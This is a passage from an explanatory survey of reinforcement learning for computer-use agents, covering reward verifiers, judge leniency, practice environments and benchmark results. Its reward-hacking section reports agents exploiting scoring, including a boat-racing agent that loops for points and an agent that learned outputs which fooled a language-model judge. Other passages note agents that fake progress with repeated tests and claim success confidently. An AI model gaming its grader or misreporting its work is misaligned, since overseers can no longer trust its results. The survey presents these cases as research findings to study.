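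The clearest jump from complete failure to success comes from programming puzzles rather than interactive tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no solutions in it could have appeared in the pretraining text. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help.

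The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with the model solving almost no problems completely. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward from that point, the model still solved fewer than 1% of problems for about another 450 steps. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved nearly all of them.

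This shows that partial credit can lead a policy to solutions that pass-or-fail training misses on a similar budget. Success may still have been possible at the start, since zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%.

Easier practice tasks can have the same effect, as they did for the model that learned to search large graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that such tasks teach skills, which are sequences of actions that tend to go together. The model can then search among a few skills instead of an enormous number of token sequences. Pretraining probably helps an agent similarly. If "fill in the name" is a familiar sequence, the agent doesn't have to discover each key press separately.

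Theory also gives the starting model a central role. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here x is a task, y is a complete response, and π_ref is the starting model. π* is the best policy when training subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from π_ref. Roughly speaking, C_cov is the number of responses that one has to sample from the starting model before finding a good one by chance. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that relies on sampling from the model must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples on the order of

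min(C_cov, exp(R_max / β))

where R_max is the largest possible reward. Take a task with one correct response, a reward of 1 and a starting success rate of one in a million. If β is 0.05, the best policy almost always succeeds, and C_cov is about a million. If β is 0.1, C_cov falls to about 22,000, but the penalty is then so strong that even the best policy succeeds only 2% of the time.

The bound limits only computation, so an algorithm that chooses carefully which responses to score may need few rewards, even if it has to generate many responses to find them. The distinction between computation and scored attempts is less helpful when an agent uses live software, because the agent usually has to carry out each action before it can see the next screen.

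Exploring one step at a time can be much more efficient. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens. If the same applied to each step of the 20-step task above, the coefficient would fall from about a million to 2. Their analysis assumes that the learner can return to intermediate points, which is easy when generating text but often impossible on a live website.

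### Learning without imitation

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, is associated with the opposite view, that agents should learn from their own experience and not by imitating people. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton earlier, put a version of this argument to Karpathy: animals learn to make sense of the world without labels or language, so an agent should be able to work out from scratch what is happening on a computer screen.

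Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built in the skill. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, so he regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute. Patel objected that human DNA holds far too little information to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning. He thinks the knowledge may hold agents back, because they do poorly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

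There is good evidence that imitation alone is not enough. Even with millions of demonstrations, Humphreys and colleagues' agent matched people only when it also learned from its own attempts. Imitation can also make a policy less varied. In 64 attempts at a question with dependent searches, Zhai and colleagues' imitation-trained model tried an average of 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the model trained with GRPO.

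Recorded demonstrations also teach little about recovering from mistakes, the skill in which Zhu and colleagues found the largest gains from reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the total loss of a policy trained to copy demonstrations can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to H²ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the probability of an error at each step.

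The breadth of the material a model imitates also matters. Zhai and colleagues' model copied only 200 expert solutions. Yue and colleagues tested a mathematics model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and it solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts (k). Imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, added abilities in that case.

The best-known successes without imitation are in board games. Hu and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which surpassed human experts by playing against itself, and compare its win-or-lose reward to the sparse rewards of interface tasks. But when a program plays against a copy of itself, one side wins unless the game is drawn, so even an unskilled program gets a mixture of successes and failures. The difficulty of a task on a library website doesn't adjust to the agent's skill, so an unskilled agent may rarely succeed.

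Learning to operate software without human text is also especially hard, because people label the controls in human language. An agent that can't read can't tell what a "Renew" link does from the pixels that spell the word. Gur and colleagues' 2018 flight-booking agent learned without pretraining or recorded demonstrations, but it needed help from a program that already had the right answers.

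## Where do rewards and practice environments come from?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, whether the policy starts from random parameters or from a language model, and ordinary software rarely provides one. Unlike a video game, which counts points, a library website only shows a thank-you page, and that page may also appear after the agent renews the wrong card. Developers therefore have to build a verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded and sets the reward accordingly. They also have to provide a practice environment.

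*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task as an instruction, a starting state for the software and a reward function, which all have to fit together. Writing one task by hand takes an expert hours. The reward can come from a script that inspects the software's final state, a model that judges screenshots, or a second agent that probes the software after the attempt.

### Scripts that inspect the final state

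For the library form, a script could query the database and give a reward of 1 if the right card has a new expiry date. Such a script runs quickly, gives the same result every time, and can check things that never appear on screen. *OSWorld* uses a separate script like this for each task.

Scripts also make mistakes. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, point out that a script cannot cover every valid result, especially for open-ended tasks such as drawing a picture. It may also stop working when the application changes, and its stored answer can go out of date, such as the name of a company's chief executive. They compared scripts with a judge based on GPT-5.5 on about 1,000 recorded attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and people who re-checked those attempts blind agreed with the judge more often than with the script.

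In *CUA-Gym*, coding agents write the reward scripts. One agent builds the starting state and a correctly completed state, and another writes the script without seeing the first agent's code. A single agent doing both jobs tends to write a script that re-checks its own construction steps instead of testing whether the task is complete. The agents repeat the process until the script distinguishes the two states. Language models then vote on the tasks and a strong agent attempts them, to filter out ambiguous or impossible ones. This produced 32,112 tasks. Another project, ScaleCUA, also generates tasks that a program can check.

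### Models that judge screenshots

A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can judge an attempt without any code written for that task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such models on 1,019 attempts at tasks on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. The models read the last five screenshots of each attempt, plus the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. About 43% of the attempts succeeded.

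The table shows four of the models and a smaller judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that the researchers trained themselves.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes it passed | Failures it passed | Accuracy on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 12.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 53.7% | 31.1% |
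| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 14.0% | 60.2% |

Most of the judges were lenient. Every judge's most common error was passing an incomplete task, which made up two-thirds of all errors. The hard set contains 284 attempts, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. About 70% of the attempts are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would match the best score in the table.

The leniency seems to come from the agent's own text. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received moved accuracy by less than half a point. A failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore quite likely to pass. But judges still need the text, particularly on the web, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed earlier.

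Giving the judges more reasoning time improved the weaker ones but barely changed the strongest. A majority vote of the top three gained only about a point, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same attempts. Running a judge again on the same attempt changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. These changes roughly cancel in an average score, but training uses each verdict separately.

The cost of judging attempts also matters. A modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at 16 tasks, requires 51,200 judgments. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. They trained the smaller judge on nearly 100,000 judgments on which strong models agreed, then on failures that looked like successes. The share of failures it accepted as successes fell from 40% to 14%, but it also began rejecting more real successes.

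Some attempts are hard for anyone to judge. Wan and colleagues put together 278 tasks for which the screenshots do not clearly show whether an attempt succeeded. A human expert judged attempts at these tasks, and about one in five of those the expert passed were failures according to the reference labels.

### Agents that probe the software

A document can look correct on screen without being saved, and a setting may be in a menu that the agent never reopened. Screenshots can miss evidence such as files, configurations and background processes (*Agentic Reward Modeling*, 2026). A second agent can look for this evidence by operating the software after the attempt ends.

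*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *CUA-Gym*, divides this work between two models, the Judge and the Probe. The Judge turns the instruction into a list of checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The attempt passes if all checks are satisfied and fails if any is violated. If the task is to add notes to every slide in a presentation, for example, finding one slide without notes is enough to fail the attempt and stop checking. If no check is violated but some are unresolved, the Judge sends those to the Probe, which operates the software and reports back. The Judge can do this at most twice per attempt.

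The researchers tested their system on 414 desktop attempts, 100 phone attempts and 100 web attempts. The table shows how often each Judge agreed with the benchmarks' own scripts.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
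| The same small model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

The prompted judges level off at 68% to 70%, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the verification strategy matters more than model size. But these are averages, and the differences on individual platforms are large. GPT-5.4 did 8 points better than the small model on desktop tasks and 9.5 points worse on phones. Size also matters among the smallest models, since prompted judges with 1 and 2 billion parameters averaged only 51% and 62%.

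The researchers first trained the Judge to imitate verification records from Kimi K2.6 whose verdicts matched the scripts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which skipping the Probe raised both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. GRPO would need several verification attempts from the same final state, but rerunning the agent may not reproduce that state, and probing changes it. The researchers therefore used one attempt per final state and compared its reward with the average across other states.

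On desktop tasks, agreement rose from 73.7% to 79.4% after imitation and to 82.0% after reinforcement learning. The trained Judge reached only 74.1% without the Probe, so the extra evidence helped. Training also made the Judge's requests more specific. In one example, the Probe failed to find a setting in nine steps when the request didn't specify where to look, but found it in two when the trained Judge's request included the menu name.

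The trained Judge barely beat prompted GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks, and on web tasks it beat the untrained small model by only 1.25 points. Agreement with a script is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. ZeroGUI, which takes a vote among several judgments of the screenshots, agreed with the scripts 65.2% of the time in this test. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared ZeroGUI's verdicts with those of human experts on attempts at 500 tasks and found 76.6% agreement. The attempts and the underlying models differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the scripts.

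Better verdicts had a modest effect on training. Before reinforcement learning, an agent solved 123 of 280 tasks in at least one of four attempts. It solved 128 after training with the prompted Judge's rewards and 132 with the trained Judge's. The four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, and a judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, making it about as accurate as the best judge in *OSReward*. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. So 95 of the 140 rewarded attempts, or 68%, are actually failures.

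The next table shows the same calculation for other success rates and for a very lenient judge, assuming Qwen3-VL-30B errs at the rates measured in *OSReward*.

| True success rate | False share of rewards, judge in the example | False share of rewards, Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 68% | 91% |
| 30% | 21% | 56% |

False rewards are most common when the agent is weak, so a good starting model makes the judge's verdicts more reliable as well.

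How much harm they do depends on the training method. If developers train a model to copy every attempt that passed, 68% of its examples at the 5% success rate will be failures. A policy gradient tolerates errors better. Let e₋ be the probability that the judge passes a failure, and e₊ the probability that it rejects a success. The expected reward is then

e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) · J(θ)

where J(θ) is the true success rate. If the error rates don't depend on what the policy does, the expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − e₊ − e₋ of its size, or 80% in the example. In a small group, though, the errors may not average out. When only one of eight attempts passes, there is still a 68% chance that it is a failure, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.47 either way.

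Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct the reward for these errors. If r̃ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), the corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

In the example, the reward is 1.125 for a pass and −0.125 for a rejection. The average reward is exactly 1 for true successes and 0 for true failures.

They estimated the error rates on a held-out third of their own tasks, then used PPO to train UI-TARS, an existing computer-use model. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, received only the instruction and the final screenshot. The table gives the success rates of agents trained separately for each operating system.

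| Rewards used in training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Judge's verdicts, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even uncorrected verdicts helped on all three systems. The correction added a further 5.1 points on average, but it is less clear why. It multiplies every reward by one number and adds another, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference to policy gradient methods in expectation. The subtraction and division in GRPO would cancel the correction completely. The further gain may therefore come from the size of PPO's updates rather than from removing bias.

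They also warn that error rates may vary between tasks and shift as the agent improves. This is the more serious problem, because if a judge consistently passes one kind of failure, training can push the policy toward it. For example, if the judge usually passes a library form that is filled in but not submitted, the agent gets almost as much reward for stopping early as for finishing.

A good judge can still be a better source of rewards than a script. Wan and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on three groups of *OSWorld* tasks, with rewards from either the original scripts or their own judge, SeekJudge. Training with SeekJudge raised success on test tasks by an average of 3.3 points more than training with the scripts (standard error 1.15), even though the scripts did the final scoring. Agents trained with the scripts did better on the training tasks, so they may have learned more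 that was specific to those tasks. But SeekJudge also gave graded scores, so the comparison does not show that its verdicts were more accurate.

### Rewards for progress

SeekJudge's graded scores include credit for individual steps. An attempt with N steps receives

R = S + (2/N) · Σ sₖ

where S is the score for the whole attempt and sₖ is the score for step k. Because the formula averages the step scores, an agent cannot raise its reward just by adding more steps of the same quality. The *CUA-Gym* scripts instead check several parts of the final state and combine the results into a score between 0 and 1. On the library form, an attempt with the right name and the wrong card number could then score higher than an empty form. Either approach gives GRPO something to compare when no attempt in a group succeeds completely.

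An agent may learn to produce signs of progress without making any. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting a program, which an agent could earn by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The researchers added checks that subtract from the reward for repeated or empty commands and never add to it. Scoring only the final state also stops an agent from earning more through repetition, but the agent may still learn to complete the easy parts of a task and leave the hard one.

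Sumyk and Kosovan expect that progress scores could make learning much more efficient. They caution that a judge of intermediate steps would need its own calibration and could introduce new biases.

### Reward hacking

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes reward hacking as the use of shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports an early example from Universe, in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players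 without finishing the race.

The game counted the points correctly, but points were a poor measure of racing, so a more accurate scorer would not have helped. When a learned judge does the scoring, an agent can also find attempts that the judge scores wrongly.

*Gaia2* (2026) reports a recent case of this with an agent that acts through tool calls. The verifier that set the rewards relied partly on a language model judge. On search tasks, the agent learned to produce outputs that made the judge pass failed attempts. This continued until the researchers added a check on output style.

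*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts an undeserved pass as reward hacking only if there is evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the grading. Otherwise, the verifier may have been too weak to detect the failure. The distinction is important for judging an agent's behaviour but matters less during training, because the reward makes the policy more likely to repeat the attempt in both cases.

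Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations, having people evaluate some of the attempts, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, though they noted that the inferred reward could itself be wrong. WebRL, a more recent system, trains its judge on attempts by the current policy so that the judge keeps up with the agent's changing behaviour. Keeping a judge reliable through long training is still an open problem, according to Hu and colleagues. One precaution that takes fairly little effort is to score a sample of attempts with a second verifier that plays no part in training. If the training score keeps rising and the second verifier's score does not, the apparent progress probably isn't real.

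### Virtual machines, copies and recordings

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so they should all start from the same state. On the real library site, one successful attempt would renew the card, and the next would start with it already renewed. For desktop programs, developers can use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. They save it with the right files and settings, then restore that saved state before each attempt.

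Websites are harder to reset because much of their state is on someone else's server. Wang and colleagues consider real sites unsuitable for training because they require logins, limit the number of requests, and don't let outsiders inspect or reset their data, so for *CUA-Gym* they used coding agents to build 94 imitation web applications. One agent researches the real product and writes a plan, another builds the copy, and a third tries every control and reports where the copy departs from the plan.

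Trainers can load any starting data into these copies, so the same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Many agents can practise at once without seeing each other's changes, and a reward script can get an exact list of what each attempt changed.

In *World of Bits*, Shi and colleagues recorded a browser's HTTP requests to real websites and the sites' responses, then replayed the responses during training. If the agent's actions led to a request that was not in the recording, the episode ended with a reward of zero.

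This preserved the look of the original pages, but only the recorded paths worked. For example, if everyone in the recordings renewed their library card through a link on the home page, an agent that tried to renew through the account page would get nothing. Training would then teach the agent to avoid that route, even if it worked on the real site.

Copies and recordings give repeatable responses and run as fast as the developers' computers allow. They also keep a lot of traffic off real sites. If each attempt at the library form sent four requests, the 51,200 attempts in Sun and colleagues' modest training run would send the library about 205,000 requests, many with wrong names or card numbers. Live sites can also delay training, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent team found when some went down or reached capacity.

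A copy of a website is less realistic than the live site because it may lack advertisements, pop-ups, slow-loading pages and routes through the site that its builders didn't think of. Sun and colleagues ran most of their web tasks on live sites because they believe no snapshot is as realistic, and used copies for some tasks that required a login.

*CUA-Gym* offers some evidence of how well practice on copies carries over. Its smaller model gained 7.6 points on a revised version of *OSWorld* but only 3.7 on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The larger model gained 10.4 and 2.0. The smaller gains on the web are a little disappointing, since most of the practice environments were web applications. WebArena also runs on copies of sites, so these results don't show how well the agents would do on live ones. Increasing the number of practice environments from 10 to 80 brought gains that more practice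 in the original 10 could not match.

### Safe exploration

Training on copies protects other people from an agent's mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) names safe exploration as one of five research problems. Safe exploration means keeping an agent from doing serious harm while it learns by trial and error. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot, which may experiment with different ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

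On the library's real site, a half-trained agent might change a stranger's address, lock an account by entering wrong card numbers, or send e-mails that nobody can take back. Resetting the agent's own computer would undo none of this. The reward comes at the end, too late to prevent the damage, and may not reflect it. For example, a script that checks only the card's expiry date gives a reward of 1 even if the agent also deleted the cardholder's phone number. A script could penalize such side effects by using the list of changes available in *CUA-Gym*'s copies, but whoever writes the script would first have to decide which changes are acceptable.

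Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested approaches such as exploring in simulation, using demonstrations to reduce the need for exploration, and having humans oversee risky actions. Simulation has a weakness, because mistakes in it have few consequences. Clark and Amodei gave the example of an agent that practises on racing games with only a small penalty for driving off the road, and then treats driving off the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher. An agent that practises on a resettable mail application could likewise learn that deleting messages does no harm. A practice environment also has to be isolated from everything else, and in 2026 some agents reached real systems during tests.

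## How are current computer-use agents trained, and how well do they work?

*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe for training a computer-use agent with generated tasks, verifier scripts and GRPO. The code, models and data are publicly available. The best agent has 9 billion parameters and completes 68.7% of the desktop tasks in *OSWorld*, compared with 41.8% for the model it was trained from and 72.4% for people.

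### Generating the tasks

In ScaleCUA, three language-model agents produce the practice tasks. The first reads documents about an application, works in a live copy of it, and writes an instruction and a script that scores the result. The second checks the instruction and script for ambiguity and faulty logic. The third tries the task in the software to check that the goal is reachable and that the script scores the final state correctly. If either finds a problem, the first agent revises its draft.

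The system produced over 24,000 candidate tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter. Each accepted task cost about a dollar and took just under four minutes. Human experts who checked 160 attempts agreed with 82.5% of the scripts' verdicts.

After a first round of training, the system uses the agent's attempts to create the next set of tasks. When an attempt fails, the system finds the earliest step where it went wrong and turns the intermediate goals into separate, easier tasks. If the agent kept mistyping the card number on the library form, for example, a new task might start on the renewal page with the name already filled in. When the agent can do several similar tasks, the system joins them into one longer instruction.

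### Choosing what to practise

Because GRPO needs groups that mix successes and failures, ScaleCUA first drops tasks on which the model almost always or almost never succeeds. During training it keeps a running success rate p̂ for each remaining task, updated as

p̂ ← 0.8 · p̂ + 0.2 · (share of the latest attempts that succeeded)

and favours tasks with a high weight

w = exp(−(p̂ − 0.5)² / (2 · 0.25²))

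The weight is highest for tasks that the agent completes half the time. These tasks are also the most likely to give GRPO a group containing both successes and failures, as the table shows for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Sampling weight | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.28 | 57% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.61 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |

A fifth of each batch comes from tasks that aren't favoured, so the agent still practises some of them and their success rates stay up to date.

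### Handling long attempts

An agent's attempt at a task can last 50 turns, and each turn adds a screenshot. Training on the whole attempt as one example makes the sequence very long and slows the model down, while treating every turn as a separate example leaves 50 to process. ScaleCUA cuts each attempt into segments that keep only the most recent screenshots, along with the text of earlier turns. With a window of five screenshots, a 50-turn attempt gives about ten segments, and each segment receives the reward of the whole attempt. Segmenting reduced the time for one training step from 750 to 265 seconds.

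The window size can also affect what the agent remembers. In one task, the agent had to save several open blog articles as PDFs named after their titles. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts with a window of five screenshots, but in none with a window of one, eight or fifteen. With one screenshot it forgot the naming rule, and with eight or more it tended to repeat itself. This task is an extreme case. In a separate comparison across *OSWorld*, the success rate was 58.9% with five screenshots and 56.4% with one.

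### What each part added

Each update used eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 256 attempts, so a full run of 1,000 updates would take 256,000. The researchers ran up to 600 virtual machines at once and used 64 GPUs. They also measured the effect of removing parts of the training recipe.

| Version | Success on *OSWorld* |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 68.7% |
| Without tasks based on the agent's own attempts | 64.6% |
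| Without the task sampler | 63.7% |
| Without the segments | 62.2% |
| Without any generated tasks | 43.9% |

The last row is the starting model, because without generated tasks there is nothing to train on. Its score is slightly higher than the 41.8% its developer reported. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on thousands of scored tasks, while the sampler contributed about 5 points and the segments about 6.5. The recipe also worked on a different starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its score from 33.9% to 67.7%.

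On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, the 9-billion-parameter agent scored 54.0%, compared with 60.3% for people and 52.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's scores ranged from 86.7% on document editing to 19.0% on writing formal proofs. Lv and colleagues list no ScienceBoard score for their starting model, so it is harder to judge how much training contributed there.

### Other ways to learn from attempts

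ARPO, an earlier system, addresses the shortage of successes. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with pioneering the use of GRPO with final-outcome rewards on long interface tasks and with adding a replay buffer, which stores successful attempts for reuse. When 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Replacing one of the failures with a stored success gives that success an advantage of 2.47, the same as if the policy had just achieved it. But the buffer can't supply the first success, and an old attempt may differ greatly from what the current policy would do.

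If all web attempts have to finish before training continues, one slow page can hold up the rest. WebAgent-R1 avoids this by collecting attempts asynchronously. Before reinforcement learning, it also has a warm-up stage that trains the model to reason about its actions.

GUI-SD-v2, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives the policy feedback on every token instead of one score per attempt. A larger model, Kimi-K3, writes hints for each step, such as what to do next or which phone number to remember. The training program then computes the policy's token probabilities twice, once without the hint (p) and once with it (q). Training reduces

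Σ p · log(p / q)

at each position in the response, where the sum is over all possible tokens. This moves the unhinted probabilities towards the hinted ones. In one mistaken response, the policy gave the word "switch" a probability of 0.68 without the hint and 0.43 with it, so training would make that mistake less likely. The method can learn from failed attempts, and it needs only one attempt per task.

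Hints help only if the model follows them, so a preliminary stage uses GRPO to train the model on the same screens with and without hints. Skipping this stage lowered the final score on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, from 67.2% to 55.2%.

The table compares training methods that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same tasks. MobileWorld is a harder phone benchmark.

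| Training | AndroidWorld, one attempt | AndroidWorld, at least one success in three | MobileWorld, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 55.2% | 17.9% |
| Copying Kimi-K3's responses | 50.9% | 56.9% | 19.7% |
| GRPO | 52.6% | 55.2% | 14.5% |
| GUI-SD-v2 | 67.2% | 79.3% | 25.6% |

GRPO improved the single-attempt score on AndroidWorld by 12 points but didn't change the three-attempt score. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, where training made successes more frequent without extending them to new problems. But GRPO here rewarded the agent for matching Kimi-K3's actions rather than for completing tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about training on outcomes, as ScaleCUA does.

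GUI-SD-v2 improved scores on both AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, but some of the gain comes from knowledge in the larger model that supplies its hints. With hints from a weaker model, Qwen3.5-Plus, GUI-SD-v2 reached only 57.8% on AndroidWorld. The MobileWorld gain is less certain because it amounts to nine of the test's 117 tasks.

### Reinforcement learning in larger systems

*Qwen-CUA* (Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters. The team had about 40,000 tasks with verifiers and enough computing power to run tens of thousands of practice environments at once. They also recorded people using specialized software such as Blender, a 3D graphics program, because an agent is unlikely to discover the knowledge it needs from final rewards alone.

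The agent was trained in several rounds. Each round used the previous model's failures to choose new demonstrations, then trained a fresh model on the updated collection. Reinforcement learning used only tasks on which at least one of eight trial attempts succeeded and at least one failed.

In the final round, reinforcement learning raised the average score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. This gain is much smaller than ScaleCUA's, but the agent was already fairly good after extensive supervised training. The 0.770 is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the version that scored best on those same tasks. After 200 more updates, the score fell to 0.762.

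The Claude and GPT scores in these comparisons have no such before-and-after figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't break down their contributions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a leading commercial agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning.

### Current scores

Many recent results come from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of *OSWorld*. By mid-2026, the best agents scored above the 72.4% that people achieved on the original *OSWorld*, although people may score differently on the revised tasks. The tasks are also short, with a typical one taking a person about two minutes.

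XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) contains 108 much longer tasks. One, an expense claim, requires the agent to read a policy, find receipts in e-mails and bank records, and revise the claim when a new message arrives. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two people independently completed each task to check that it was possible, but this does not measure the human success rate.

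*OSWorld 2.0* has two scores. The full-completion score counts only tasks that earn full credit, and the partial-credit score is the average credit over all 108 tasks (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). There are about 27 checkpoints per task. If they had equal weight, an agent that passed 26 of 27 on every task would have a partial-credit score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero.

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | *OSWorld 2.0*, full completion | *OSWorld 2.0*, partial credit | *OSWorld 2.0* result published |
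|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 18.2% | 48.9% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% | June 2026 |
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2% | 18.5% | 48.4% | August 2026 |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% | 21.2% | 53.3% | August 2026 |

The scores for the two Qwen agents come from their developers. Qwen-CUA-Max, a version with over a trillion parameters, did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 on full completion and slightly worse on partial credit, so the two are about equal on these tasks.

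OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra state of the art in computer use. It released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurement, the newer version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. This gain is weak evidence of better screen control, because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the test's public tasks.

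### Longer tasks

Success on *OSWorld 2.0* falls sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No agent in the comparison fully completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 or 500 barely changed the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the task rather than to poor clicking or coding. Agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

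Mistakes in basic control still cause some failures. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and found that agents made clicking mistakes and took actions that served no subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on the subgoals, compared with 83.4% on *OSWorld*.

Training may not prepare agents for such long work. ScaleCUA stops each attempt after 50 turns, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on *OSWorld 2.0* when it took one action per turn. *Qwen-CUA* describes a way to build longer practice tasks out of phases. Once a script confirms that a phase is complete, the system saves the software's state and can start the next phase from there. The agent can then practise a late phase without first completing the earlier ones.

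### Unfamiliar applications and changed layouts

A high benchmark score doesn't show that an agent can use software it has never practised on. ScaleCUA's training tasks cover all ten of *OSWorld*'s application categories and all six ScienceBoard applications, but very few of them have nearly the same goal as a test task (0.19% for *OSWorld* and 0.36% for ScienceBoard). The results are therefore good evidence that the agent can do new tasks, but only in familiar programs.

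Qwen-CUA offers somewhat broader evidence, scoring 46.3% on a benchmark with more than 200 applications, compared with 33.1% for Qwen3.7, an earlier general model. On a set of macOS tasks, it scored 69.2%, compared with 57.1% for Qwen3.7. But its training covered a wide range of professional software, so it may have trained on some of the test applications.

A newer benchmark, OS-Omni, gives agents long tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents are much worse than people at handling different platforms.

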